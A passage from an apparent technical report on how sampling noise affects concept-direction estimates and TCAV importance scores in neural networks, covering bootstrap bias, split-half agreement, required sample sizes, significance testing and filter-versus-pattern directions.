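| With a fixed concept set, the variance of the difference of means falls like 1/N | 30-fold fall in three of six layers, as predicted; 6-fold to 21-fold in the others | Mostly; scaling may explain the exceptions |
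| The same variance falls like one over the total number of examples when both sets change | Approximately so on bird images, from 40 to 400 examples | Yes |
| The variance of logistic regression falls like 1/N once references are plentiful | 2-fold to 7.5-fold fall by N = 300, where 1/N gives 30-fold | Not at these sizes |
| The variance of the linear SVM falls like 1/N | 1.3-fold to 2.5-fold fall by N = 300 | No |
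| With evenly spread variance and far more dimensions than examples, the SVM is about as stable as the difference of means | Variance of 0.498 against 0.035 in ResNet-50 | No; activations probably violate the condition |
| More concept examples make the direction more stable | Variance fell in all four kinds of data | Yes, but without a measured rate |
| A heavier penalty makes logistic regression more stable | Variance was lowest at the heaviest of three penalties | Yes, in one small network |
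| When both sets change, a limited concept set leaves a floor of T₁/n₁ | No experiment added references while redrawing a concept set of fixed size | Untested |
| The Fisher direction is unstable unless examples greatly outnumber dimensions | Neither group redrew samples for the Fisher direction | Untested |

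## Estimating the stability of a direction from one dataset

Most analysts have only one concept set and one reference set, with no larger pool to redraw from. For the difference of means d, the redraw cosine is about |δ|²/(|δ|² + V), where V = T₁/n₁ + T₀/n₀ is the total variance. Analysts can estimate both |δ|² and V, and therefore the cosine, from a single dataset.

### Correcting the squared length

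The obvious estimate of |δ|² is |d|², but sampling error adds length, so |d|² averages |δ|² + V. Subtracting an estimate of V removes the bias:

L = |d|² − tr Σ̂₁/n₁ − tr Σ̂₀/n₀.

*High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives this formula and credits it to Bai and Saranadasa, who in 1996 wanted to test whether two populations have the same mean. Dividing L by |d|² gives an estimate of the redraw cosine:

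R̂ = 1 − (tr Σ̂₁/n₁ + tr Σ̂₀/n₀)/|d|².

With 50 concept examples, 500 references, a total spread of 100 in each class and |δ|² = 4, |d|² is typically 6.2, the correction is 2.2 and R̂ is 0.65. Without the concept term in the correction, R̂ would be 0.97, which is the redraw cosine when only the references are new.

Chen and Qin (2010), in *A two-sample test for high-dimensional data with applications to gene-set testing*, derive the same quantity differently. The squared length of an average is the average of all inner products between pairs of examples, including each example with itself. Those self-products cause the bias, so Chen and Qin leave them out. Their statistic is unbiased even if the two covariances differ, and it equals L exactly when each Σ̂ uses the usual divisor, one less than the set size.

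Chen and Qin also give the variance of L. When the concept is weak and the two classes have the same covariance Σ and equally many examples, the standard deviation of L is √(2/k) times V, where k = (tr Σ)²/tr(Σ²) is an effective number of dimensions. With 2,048 equally noisy dimensions, the standard deviation is about 3% of V. In the earlier spiked example, where k is 79, it is 16%. If two directions share nearly all the variance, it is as large as V itself, and L is of little use for measuring a weak concept. L can also be negative, which means only that the data show no difference between the classes.

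### Agreement between halves

An analyst can instead divide both sets at random into two halves, compute a direction from each half and take the cosine r between them. Each half has half the examples, so its total variance is 2V and

r = |δ|²/(|δ|² + 2V).

Solving for V/|δ|² gives (1 − r)/(2r). Substituting this into the redraw cosine for the full sample gives

R = 2r/(1 + r).

For example, if the cosine between the directions from the two halves is 0.5, the full-sample redraw cosine is 0.67. This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which dates from 1910 and was developed for mental tests. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses the original version, for correlations, to estimate how reproducibly a language model's answers to particular questions change when irrelevant text is added.

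The two methods are closely related. The errors of the two halves are independent, so the inner product of their differences of means has expected value |δ|². Its average over every way of halving both sets is exactly L. Neuroscientists use the same property to measure distances between noisy activity patterns, as *Representational models* and *Statistical inference on representational geometries* explain.

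Splitting the dataset in half works for any estimator, but the formula 2r/(1 + r) assumes that doubling the sample halves the variance relative to the squared length. The SVM directions in ResNet-50 improved far more slowly than this as references were added. For such a method the formula is too optimistic, and reporting r itself, as the redraw cosine at half the sample size, is safer.

In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) applied the method to sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba. Each pair of texts contrasted a pleased message with an annoyed one on the same topic. They used ten topics to choose a layer in each of four language models, then split the other fifteen topics, with four pairs each, into halves 100 times. The table gives the range over the four models for the last token's activation, with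 the Spearman–Brown correction added.

| Language | Agreement between halves | Redraw cosine for all 60 pairs | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.74–0.87 | 0.85–0.93 | 97–100% |
| Hausa | 0.59–0.76 | 0.74–0.86 | 77–87% |
| Yoruba | 0.10–0.40 | 0.18–0.57 | 63–74% |

Said and colleagues caution that the assumptions behind the correction may not hold for activations. They also found lower agreement for the weights of logistic regression probes than for the difference of means in all 23 comparisons. For English in the smallest Gemma 4 model, the agreement was 0.52 for the probe weights and 0.86 for the difference of means. The comparison somewhat favours the difference of means because they chose the layers to suit it.

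Using a hundred random splits keeps the result from depending on any one split, but it adds no data. To measure the remaining uncertainty, Said and colleagues left out each topic in turn and recomputed the agreement. The lowest Yoruba value, 0.10, has an approximate 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.30.

High agreement can also be misleading. In one model, the Yoruba halves agreed at 0.94 in an early layer, but the direction had a cosine of 0.997 with one that separates long texts from short ones, so the agreement reflected sentence length.

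### Why the bootstrap is too optimistic

The bootstrap draws a new sample of the same size with replacement from the existing one and refits the direction. Analysts often repeat this many times and report the average cosine between the refitted directions and the full-data direction. In high dimensions, this cosine greatly overstates stability.

Write d = δ + e for the full-data direction and d + e* for a bootstrap direction. The resampling error e* has a squared length of about V, like e, and is nearly perpendicular to d if the variance is spread over many dimensions. The squared cosine between the two directions is therefore about

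|d|²/(|d|² + V) = (|δ|² + V)/(|δ|² + 2V).

Let s = |δ|²/V, which is |δ|²/(c tr Σ) when the classes share a covariance. The squared bootstrap cosine is (s + 1)/(s + 2), whereas the redraw cosine is s/(s + 1). Every resample contains the original error e, so the bootstrap counts e as part of the signal. When there is no concept, s is zero, but the bootstrap cosine is still √(1/2), or 0.71.

Eliminating s converts a bootstrap cosine b into a redraw cosine:

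R = 2 − 1/b².

This conversion is this report's own derivation, and it applies to the difference of means.

| Bootstrap cosine with full-data direction | Agreement between halves | Redraw cosine | Cosine to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Refitting on overlapping subsets has the same problem. If each refit drops a random 20% of the examples, as in Gao and colleagues' procedure, the differences of means from two refits have an average cosine of about 0.80 even when the data are pure noise.

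The bootstrap does estimate V itself well for the difference of means. An analyst could therefore subtract the total variance of the bootstrap vectors from |d|², but this only reproduces L with more computation.

For methods that fit weights, even the bootstrap variance can be wrong. *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?* (2016) examined this problem for linear regression. When the number of dimensions is a fixed fraction of the number of examples, resampling whole examples overstates the variance of the coefficients, while resampling only the residuals understates it (recounted by Liang and Ma, 2026, in *Diffusion Bootstrap for High-Dimensional Linear Models*). One reason for the overstatement is that a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. With 150 examples in 100 dimensions, a bootstrap sample has about 95 distinct examples, too few to invert the within-class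 covariance for a Fisher direction.

Clarté, Vandenbroucque and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of Bootstrap and Subsampling in High-dimensional Regularized Regression*, found that when there are more dimensions than examples, both kinds of bootstrap instead understate the variance of lightly penalised ridge regression. A well-chosen penalty reduced the error but did not eliminate it, and the results for logistic regression were similar. The estimates became reliable only when examples greatly outnumbered dimensions, which is rarely true of concept sets.

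### A bootstrap threshold for moral concepts

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used a bootstrap of this kind to check the stability of probe directions. The study trained probes for six "moral foundations", such as care and fairness, in the 2,048-dimensional layers of the language model OLMo-2 1B. Each probe had 32 training pairs, each consisting of a moral sentence and a matched neutral one. The study resampled the pairs 200 times, retrained the probe each time, and counted a direction as stable if its average cosine with the full-data direction exceeded 0.8.

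The averages ranged from 0.740 to 0.852. No direction in the first three layers passed, but 59 of the 60 in the last ten layers did. In the 7B version of the model, 110 of 192 directions passed.

If these directions were differences of means, the threshold of 0.8 would correspond to a redraw cosine of 0.44, or an angle of 64 degrees between directions from two independent sets of 32 pairs, and the observed range would correspond to redraw cosines of 0.17 to 0.62. For moral dilemmas, with 16 training pairs each, Reblitz-Richardson lowered the threshold to 0.7, and 239 of 240 directions passed. A difference of means would be expected to pass that test on pure noise.

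But the directions were the weights of trained probes, and their cosines with the differences of means were only 0.67 to 0.72. The noise level for such a probe could be higher or lower than 0.71:

- With 64 examples in 2,048 dimensions, a hyperplane can separate the classes, so a fully trained probe without a penalty approaches the hard-margin SVM. Repeated examples have no effect on that SVM. If every distinct example is a support vector with about the same weight, pure noise scores √0.63, or about 0.80.
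- These probes had only 50 passes of training with Adam, an optimiser whose early steps move every weight by a similar amount, however large or small its gradient. In the extreme case, the weights would keep only the signs of the coordinates of d, and pure noise would score about 0.50.
- The study did not fix the random seed for training, so different starting weights may have lowered the cosines further.

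One can measure the noise level directly by swapping the moral and neutral labels in a random half of the pairs and repeating the whole procedure, including the bootstrap. Any stability that remains comes from the method, because the swapped data contain no consistent moral direction.

Unstable directions also affect the study's main comparison, which uses cosines between foundations. If two estimates have independent errors, the cosine between them is about √(R₁R₂) times the cosine between their targets, where R₁ and R₂ are their redraw cosines. Reblitz-Richardson found an average cosine of 0.26 between foundations. With redraw cosines of 0.44, the average cosine between the targets would be about 0.59. The foundations would then be more alike than they appear, but still far from the 0.95 that the study required for a single shared direction. The evidence for a shared component is more robust,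 because independent noise does not push cosines upwards, and six non-moral concepts with the same number of pairs and the same kind of probe had an average cosine of only 0.013.

In the 7B model, Reblitz-Richardson also compared differences of means with those computed from separately written moral vignettes. The cosines were only 0.07 to 0.21. There were just five vignettes per foundation, so the low cosines could reflect sampling error, a different target or both.

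### Keeping documents and pairs together

All these methods assume independent units, but tokens from the same document are dependent, so the analyst should keep each document whole when splitting or resampling. Suppose 50 documents of 100 tokens each have the design effect of 20.8 from the earlier example, and the true redraw cosine is 0.5. Treating the tokens as independent makes the estimate of V about 21 times too small and gives an R̂ of 0.98. Using one vector per document avoids this error.

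The right unit to split by depends on the data. Said and colleagues kept all four pairs on a topic in the same half. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) described each of 768 patients to four language models, using 45 prompt configurations per model. When testing their probes, they kept all of a patient's activations in one fold. Splitting by prompt would have put the same patient in both the training and test data.

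Matched pairs also need to stay together, but here the usual formula overestimates V. The two sentences in a pair often share a topic, and subtracting one from the other cancels much of that shared variation. V is then the total variance of the pair differences divided by the number of pairs, which can be much smaller than T₁/n₁ + T₀/n₀.

*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) shows that directions for different concepts can look more similar when they are computed from the same speakers. The paper reports emotion directions in a speech model, computed first from recordings of ten speakers and then from separate groups of five. Between groups, the "angry" directions had a cosine of 0.65 with each other and 0.60 with the "surprise" directions. The paper attributes about a third of the apparent similarity between emotions to shared speakers. But part of the drop in similarity between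 separate groups comes from using fewer speakers. At these levels of agreement, halving the number of speakers would by itself lower the cosines by nearly a fifth.

### How many examples are enough

The same formulas show how many examples a wanted redraw cosine R requires. With m examples in each class and a common covariance, V is 2 tr Σ/m. Setting |δ|²/V equal to R/(1 − R) gives

m = 2 · (tr Σ/|δ|²) · R/(1 − R).

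If a pilot sample gives tr Σ/|δ|² = 20, using L for |δ|², then a redraw cosine of 0.95 requires 2 × 20 × 19 = 760 examples per class. A cosine of 0.9 requires 360 per class, and 0.99 requires 3,960. Even with unlimited reference examples, 0.95 requires at least 380 concept examples.

An analyst who has only a redraw cosine R₀ from a pilot can estimate the sample size needed for a target cosine R by multiplying the pilot's size by [R/(1 − R)]/[R₀/(1 − R₀)]. The estimate is sensitive to errors in R₀. With a pilot of 50 examples per class and a target of 0.95, it is 950 per class if R₀ is 0.5, but about 630 if R₀ is 0.6.

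For clustered data, the sample size in the calculation is the number of clusters. In Said and colleagues' least stable English case, fifteen topics gave a redraw cosine of 0.85, so reaching 0.95 would take about 50 topics. In their least stable Yoruba case, it would take nearly 1,300 topics, or about 330 using the upper end of that case's interval. The interval includes zero, so there may be no consistent direction at that layer.

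## What an unstable direction does to concept importance scores

Kim and colleagues' score for how much a concept matters to a network's output uses only the signs of certain numbers, so its sampling error behaves differently from that of the direction. The score can be stable even when the direction is unstable, or stay noisy while the direction steadily improves.

### Sensitivity and the TCAV score

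For one photograph of a zebra, let z be the gradient of the network's "zebra" output with respect to the activation at the chosen layer. Kim and colleagues define the sensitivity of that output to the concept as the directional derivative zᵀŵ, the rate at which the output rises as the activation moves along the concept direction ŵ. The TCAV score (from "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of the class's inputs with positive sensitivity. A score near 1 means the concept raises the output for almost every zebra photograph, a score near 0 means it almost never does, and 0.5 means it has no consistent effect.

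The gradient doesn't depend on the concept and reference sets, so redrawing them changes the sensitivity only through ŵ. Its variance is

zᵀCov(ŵ)z,

which falls like 1/N whenever the covariance of the direction does. For the difference of means with a common covariance, it equals c·zᵀΣz. A gradient that points along noisy coordinates therefore gives a noisy sensitivity. For the Fisher direction, whose covariance is roughly proportional to Σ⁻¹, the quiet coordinates cause the trouble instead.

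Errors in the direction that are perpendicular to the gradient z have no effect on the sensitivity. In the earlier example with 2,048 dimensions, Σ = I, |δ| = 10 and 32 examples in each set, two independently estimated directions were typically 64 degrees apart, but for a gradient of length 1, the sensitivity has a standard deviation of only 0.25. If the gradient has a cosine of 0.1 with δ, the mean sensitivity is 1, or four standard deviations, and the sign is wrong in about one redraw in 30,000. A gradient unrelated to the concept would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 with δ, and the sign would be wrong in about one redraw in five.

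### Votes that keep flipping

In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor and colleagues model the sensitivity of one input as normal with mean μ and variance σ²/N, where N is the number of examples behind the direction. The input casts a vote of 1 if its sensitivity is positive and 0 otherwise. The vote has mean

p = Φ(√N μ/σ)

and variance p(1 − p). If μ isn't zero, p tends to 0 or 1 as N grows and the variance vanishes. If μ is exactly zero, p is always 1/2 and the variance is always 1/4. More examples bring the sensitivity closer to zero, but its sign remains a coin toss.

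For inputs with μ/σ near zero, the variance of the vote falls slowly as N grows. Getting it below 0.05 takes an N of about 260 if μ/σ is 0.1, and about 26,000 if μ/σ is 0.01. For the difference of means with sets of equal size, a μ/σ of 0.1 means that the class means differ along z by a fifth of the within-class standard deviation.

Using more zebra photographs doesn't remove the instability, because all of them share the same estimated direction and the signs of their sensitivities can flip together. Suppose each input counts as 1 if its sensitivity is positive and 0 otherwise. If two neutral inputs have sensitivities with correlation r, the covariance of their counts is arcsin(r)/(2π). If every zebra has the same gradient and that gradient is neutral, the TCAV score jumps between 0 and 1 however many zebras the analyst includes.

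Wenkmann and Garreau call inputs on or near the boundary "borderline points" and use them to explain why, in many of their experiments, the variance of the TCAV score first fell as references were added and then, surprisingly, levelled off. They fitted the curve a/N + b to this variance, where N is now the number of references. The table gives the square root of b, the standard deviation that would remain with unlimited references. A dash marks combinations without a published fit, and the ranges cover the concepts "male" and "female".

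| Layer | Logistic regression | Linear SVM | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, layer2 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| ResNet-50, layer3 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| BERT, encoder layer 2 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| BERT, encoder layer 4 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| CLIP, vision layer 4 | 0.03 | 0.07 | – |
| CLIP, vision layer 8 | 0.04 | 0.14 | – |
| Income classifier, input layer | – | 0.27–0.28 | 0.14 |
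| Income classifier, hidden layer | – | 0.23–0.31 | 0.02 |

The plateaus are small for ResNet-50 but large enough in the income classifier to reverse a conclusion. With a standard deviation of 0.3, a concept could easily score 0.7 in one run and 0.4 in the next.

### Whether borderline inputs explain the plateaus

If only the votes of borderline inputs are still changing, the score can't move by more than the share of those inputs, and its standard deviation is at most half that share. For logistic regression in BERT, a plateau of 0.15 would then require at least 30% of the inputs to be borderline. For the difference of means in the same layer, the fit has essentially no plateau. The two methods have different targets, so an input can be borderline for one and not for the other, but such a large gap suggests another cause.

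The directions themselves are the more likely cause. The variance of the SVM and logistic regression directions fell much more slowly than 1/N, which would make the votes slower to stabilise. The difference-of-means direction followed 1/N more closely, and so did its score. In the fits for ResNet-50 and BERT, the variance of the score fell 10-fold to 30-fold between 10 and 300 references for the difference of means, but only 1.5-fold to 8-fold for the SVM. Wenkmann and Garreau write that the score's variance stays roughly constant in most settings, which describes the SVM much better than the difference of means.

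Theory also predicts that the variance falls like 1/N for a large class with varied gradients. An input's vote is uncertain when |μ|/σ is below roughly 1/√N. If μ/σ is spread smoothly around zero, the share of uncertain inputs shrinks like 1/√N. Even if these inputs all flip together, the variance they cause is proportional to the square of their share, so it falls like 1/N. The variance levels off permanently only if a fixed share of inputs is exactly neutral (μ = 0).

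Small networks could come close to that. In a network of rectified units, the gradient of an output is constant over regions of the input space, so many inputs may have exactly the same gradient and the same μ/σ. If that ratio is close to zero, they all remain uncertain until N is very large. This may be why the income classifier has the highest plateaus.

### Several runs or one pooled direction

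Kim and colleagues had already recommended repeated runs, and Wenkmann and Garreau tested how to divide the references among the runs. They split 2,000 references into s equal subsets, computed a direction and a TCAV score from each, and averaged the scores. The variance of the average fell like 1/s. They therefore recommend several runs of modest size instead of one large run for a stable score, although doubling the number of runs took about 1.5 times as long.

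The 1/s rule assumes that a run's variance doesn't depend on its number of references. This is nearly true on a plateau. For logistic regression in layer2 of ResNet-50, extrapolating the published fit gives a variance of 0.0014 for one run with 2,000 references and 0.00015 for the average of ten runs with 200 each. But for the difference of means in BERT's encoder layer 4, both options give 0.0002. The score's variance there falls as 1/N, so each of the ten small runs has ten times the variance of the large one, and averaging them only offsets that increase.

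Schnoor and colleagues object that splitting also biases the score. A direction estimated from a smaller batch is noisier, so the mean of each vote is closer to 1/2. With s batches, the mean of the averaged vote is Φ(√(N/s) μ/σ), and averaging more votes doesn't move it any closer to the correct value. The table shows the result for a single input with μ/σ = 0.1 and the examples split into five batches. With unlimited data, the vote would be 1.

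| Examples in total | One run: mean | One run: variance | Average of five: mean | Average of five: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.74 | 0.194 | 0.61 | 0.048 |
| 160 | 0.90 | 0.092 | 0.71 | 0.041 |
| 400 | 0.98 | 0.022 | 0.81 | 0.030 |

With 40 examples, splitting cuts the variance to a quarter and lowers the average squared error, which counts both variance and bias, from 0.26 for one run to 0.20 for the average. With 400 examples, splitting raises the variance as well as the bias, and the error rises from 0.02 to 0.06. For an exactly neutral input, whose vote should be 1/2, splitting always helps because it lowers the variance from 0.25 to 0.05 without introducing any bias.

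The best choice therefore depends on how many inputs are close to neutral, which the analyst doesn't know in advance. The bias also makes scores hard to compare across studies. If every zebra had μ/σ = 0.1, the score for the same network and concept would be about 0.61 in a study with 8 examples per run and 0.81 in one with 80. Averaging over more runs would make each score more precise but wouldn't remove the difference between them.

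### Replacing the hard vote with a smooth one

Schnoor and colleagues propose keeping all the examples together and changing the vote. Let τ be the standard deviation of the input's sensitivity, √(zᵀCov(ŵ)z). The smooth vote is

Φ(κ · zᵀŵ/τ),

where κ sets how steeply the vote rises from 0 to 1. A sensitivity far from zero still counts as almost 0 or almost 1, but one near zero counts as about 1/2. As κ grows, the smooth vote approaches the original hard vote.

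Smoothing can also distinguish a concept that has no effect from one that lowers the output. An input with a gradient of zero has a sensitivity of exactly zero, which the hard rule in the original score counts as a vote of 0. A concept that doesn't affect the output for any input therefore scores 0, the same as a concept that lowers the output for every input. A smooth rule can count inputs with zero sensitivity as 1/2.

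The paper singles out two values of κ. The first, κ = 1/√(s − 1), gives the same mean as averaging over s batches and never a larger variance. For the difference of means, with both sets split into s equal batches, the pooled direction is the average of the batch directions. If the activations are normal, then given the pooled direction, each batch direction is normally distributed around it, with s − 1 times the pooled direction's covariance. The probability that a batch's vote is 1, given the pooled direction, is therefore the smooth vote. The average over batches equals the smooth vote plus noise from how the examples were assigned to batches, which pooling removes.

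This argument carries over from single inputs to the score of a whole class, even though the inputs share one direction. For neutral inputs, the reduction in variance is about a third. (An earlier version of the paper used a logistic curve and several approximations, and put the reduction at about half.)

The second choice, κ = 1, gives a calibrated probability. If the analyst has no prior belief about μ, then Φ(zᵀŵ/τ) is the probability that μ is positive given the observed sensitivity. Compared with this probability, the hard vote is overconfident, because it is always 0 or 1, even when the evidence is almost evenly balanced. The average over more than two batches is underconfident. The next table continues the example with μ/σ = 0.1 and five batches, for which the first choice is κ = 1/2.

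| Examples in total | κ = 1/2: mean | κ = 1/2: variance | κ = 1: mean | κ = 1: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.61 | 0.030 | 0.67 | 0.071 |
| 160 | 0.71 | 0.024 | 0.81 | 0.044 |
| 400 | 0.81 | 0.015 | 0.92 | 0.017 |

The vote with κ = 1/2 is strictly better than the average of five runs but has the same bias. With κ = 1, the vote's average squared error is 0.18 at 40 examples and 0.02 at 400, about the same as or slightly lower than that of the better of the two hard-vote methods at each size.

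However, neither choice makes the vote of a neutral input converge, because dividing by τ increases the sensitivity as fast as additional data reduce it. With κ = 1, the vote of a neutral input is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12, or 0.083. With κ = 1/2, the variance is 0.032. Both variances are lower than the hard vote's 0.25, but they too stay the same at every sample size. A vote Φ(α·zᵀŵ) with the same α at every sample size would converge to 1/2 for a neutral input, but its value for other inputs would depend on the lengths of z and ŵ.

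### Standardising each input

The noise τ differs between inputs because their gradients differ. If two zebra images both have a sensitivity of 0.2, but τ is 0.1 for one and 0.4 for the other, their calibrated votes are 0.98 and 0.69. A single steepness for the whole class would give both the same vote. The spread of sensitivities across the class can't replace τ, because it also includes real differences in how much the concept matters to each input.

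Standardising also makes the length of the concept direction irrelevant. FastCAV and the difference of means, which differ only in length, give identical votes.

For the difference of means, the analyst can compute τ without a p by p covariance matrix by projecting every concept and reference activation onto z and taking the sample variances v₁ and v₀ of the two groups of projections. Then τ² is approximately v₁/n₁ + v₀/n₀, and zᵀd/τ is the two-sample t statistic for unequal variances. Under the normal approximation, the calibrated vote is therefore one minus the one-sided p-value of a test of whether the concept examples lie further along z than the references. Its accuracy depends on the number of examples, not on p.

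The guarantee that pooling never increases the variance assumes normal activations and the true covariance, so it may not hold exactly with an estimated τ. It also applies only to the difference of means. For an SVM whose directions hardly improve as references are added, the pooled direction may be no better than a single batch's, and averaging over runs is still sensible.

The 1/N decline that Schnoor and colleagues found on bird photographs supports the central assumption of their model. In the same experiment, they split each sample into five batches, which leaves only eight examples per batch in the smallest setting, where the normal approximation is least certain.

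### What the significance test establishes

Kim and colleagues guard against meaningless directions by applying a two-sided t-test to the scores from repeated runs (typically 500). They count a concept as related to the class if its mean score differs significantly from 0.5 after a correction for testing two hypotheses.

The test rules out one unlucky set of references as the cause, but not an unlucky concept set, because every run uses the same concept set.

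Even a set of random images can test as a significant concept. Suppose the "concept" set holds 50 random images, each run uses 50 new references from the same population, and every input in the class has the same gradient z. By chance, the average of the concept set lies slightly to one side of the population mean along z, and this offset is the same in every run. The references add an error of the same typical size that changes from run to run. The share of runs with a positive sensitivity is then the standard normal distribution function Φ evaluated at a standard normal random number, so it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. With 500 runs, any share outside roughly 0.45 to 0.55 is significant, so the meaningless concept comes out significant about 90% of the time.

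With 30 runs, the same calculation gives about 60%. Adding runs makes false positives more frequent because it measures the chance offset more precisely. Larger reference sets have the same effect because they remove the only error that varies between runs. Consistent scores are therefore weak evidence that a concept is meaningful.

A better comparison is to replace the concept set with many random sets of the same size, compute the average score for each, and check whether the real concept's score is more extreme than nearly all of them. Unlike the t-test, this accounts for the sampling error of the concept set. It needs no additional concept examples, but it assumes that concept examples vary about as much as random images.

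A statistically significant score can also reflect a small effect. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, the mean of 500 independent runs has a standard error of 0.007, so a mean score of 0.52 differs significantly from 0.5. That difference would be too small to matter for most purposes, and it could come from a few inputs with barely positive sensitivities.

The test can also miss real effects. If stripes strongly raise the output for half of a class and strongly lower it for the other half, the score is 0.5 in every run and the test rejects the concept. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the magnitudes of the sensitivities instead of their signs. The average squared sensitivity would detect such a concept, but sampling error inflates it, just as it inflates |d|², so the analyst would have to subtract the average of τ². The plain average sensitivity would miss the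 concept because the two halves cancel, but it is a linear function of the direction, so its variance falls as fast as the direction's and it avoids the plateau.

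## How the reference set and the estimator change the target direction

Two concept directions may differ because of sampling noise, different targets, or both. Adding examples reduces the noise but does not change the difference between the targets.

An analyst can separate the two causes by splitting both sets into halves and applying the earlier correction for independent errors, r/√(R₁R₂). R₁ is the cosine between the first method's directions from the two halves, R₂ is the same quantity for the second method, and r is the cosine between the first method's direction from one half and the second method's direction from the other. If R₁ is 0.8, R₂ is 0.5 and r is 0.3, the cosine between the targets is about 0.47, and more data will not raise the cosine between the two methods' directions above that. Fitting both methods to the same examples would not give the cosine between the targets,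 because both directions would contain the same sampling error. The correction becomes unreliable when R₁ or R₂ is close to zero.

### Filters and patterns

The weights of a linear classifier are a filter that combines the coordinates into the score that best separates the classes. A pattern instead describes how the activations change when the concept is present. Haufe and colleagues drew this distinction in 2014 for brain imaging, and *Navigating Neural Space* applied it to concept vectors.

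The pattern that belongs to a score wᵀx is the covariance of each coordinate with that score, Σₓw, where Σₓ is the covariance of all activations with both classes together. If a share π₁ of the examples shows the concept and π₀ does not, then Σₓ = Σ + π₁π₀δδᵀ. For the Fisher filter β = Σ⁻¹δ this gives

Σₓβ = (1 + π₁π₀Δ²)δ,

as Sadeghi and Becker show in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026). The pattern of the Fisher filter is therefore δ, the target of the difference of means. The same algebra holds exactly in a sample, as long as S has an inverse. Multiplying the estimated Fisher direction by the sample covariance of all activations gives a multiple of d, and so removes the noise that inverting S had added.

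Filters and patterns respond in opposite ways to a change of units. With δ = (1, 1) and Σ = I, they are identical. Multiplying the first coordinate by 1,000 changes the pattern to (1000, 1) and the filter to (0.001, 1). The cosine between them drops to 0.002, even though the filter still gives every input the same score. *Navigating Neural Space* proves that the weights of unpenalized logistic regression behave in the same way. A low cosine between a filter and a pattern may therefore be due mostly to coordinates having very different scales.

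### A distractor in two dimensions

An example adapted from the same paper shows how a filter can point away from the concept even with unlimited data. The concept raises the first coordinate by 1 and leaves the second alone, so δ = (1, 0). Each coordinate has independent noise of variance 0.1. A distractor, say the brightness of the photograph, moves both coordinates together along (1, 1) with variance v, and varies in the same way in both classes. Then β is proportional to

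(0.1 + v/2, −v/2).

As in the earlier example with two correlated coordinates, subtracting the second cancels much of the unrelated variation, here brightness, from the first.

| Variance of the distractor | Angle between β and δ | Accuracy along β | Accuracy along δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 94% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 18° | 91% | 90% |
| 1 | 40° | 88% | 74% |
| 10 | 44° | 87% | 59% |

As the distractor grows, the filter turns until it is almost perpendicular to the distractor. This keeps the accuracy high but makes the filter worse for steering. At v = 1, a unit step along β raises the first coordinate by 0.77 and lowers the second by 0.64, which changing the concept never does.

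The choice of estimator can also distort sensitivity tests. *Navigating Neural Space* considers a network whose output is the first coordinate minus the second, and a concept that raises both equally and so has no effect on the output. The difference of means gave a sensitivity of zero whichever way the distractor pointed, while the sensitivity from an SVM depended on the distractor.

A distractor changes the direction of the difference of means only when it is related to the labels. For example, if the concept photographs are brighter on average than the reference photographs, by 1 along the distractor's direction, the difference of means turns by 22.5 degrees. The Fisher direction at v = 1 turns by only 7 degrees, because it gives little weight to that noisy direction. References matched for brightness would remove this error, but adding more mismatched ones would not.

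### Evidence from image networks

*Navigating Neural Space* compared the difference of means with four filters: SVM, logistic regression, ridge and lasso. It inserted artificial concepts, such as a printed timestamp, into medical images and used each altered image's activation minus the original's as the true direction. In VGG16, the difference of means had a higher average cosine with these true directions at every convolutional layer and on all three datasets, but the SVM separated the examples better.

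This comparison favours the difference of means almost by construction, because a pattern measures the average change in activation when a concept appears. The applications are a more independent test. In one, the network learned to use the timestamp as a shortcut for melanoma, and further training penalised its sensitivity along the estimated direction. The table gives its accuracy afterwards on test images that all had a timestamp, where a network that still relied on the shortcut would do badly.

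| Network | No correction | SVM | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 28% | 36% | 37% | 69% |
| ResNet50 | 51% | 68% | 69% | 71% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55% | 65% | 67% | 72% |
| Vision Transformer | 67% | 61% | 72% | 73% |

The gain is large for VGG16 and small for the others. With real plasters in the photographs instead of artificial timestamps, every direction gave nearly the same accuracy. The choice of direction is also only one part of such a correction. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared several ways to remove shortcuts when data are scarce. The most consistently effective method generates counterfactual training images instead of penalising a concept direction.

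A second test used synthetic birds. One part, such as a particular beak, defined each class, and all other parts were random, so an accurate network had to rely on the defining part. The TCAV scores from the difference of means showed this dependence perfectly in all three networks of the main comparison, but the scores from the filters did so only in ResNet18. Most of the filters were more than 90% accurate on new examples, so checking their accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

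*Navigating Neural Space* acknowledges that the filter is better than the pattern for detecting a concept. Its example is the concept bottleneck model, which scores an input on a list of concepts and predicts the class from those scores. In such a model, the direction matters only because it affects how accurate the scores are. In the two-dimensional example with v = 1, replacing the filter with the pattern would raise the error rate from 12% to 26%.

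### The reference set defines the contrast

The target of the difference of means is μ₁ − μ₀, so changing the reference population moves it by exactly as much as μ₀ changes. The Fisher target also moves, and it depends on the class proportions too when the class covariances differ in shape. Nicolson and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison of datasets by Ramaswamy and colleagues for the point that concept-based explanations are sensitive to the examples used to produce them.

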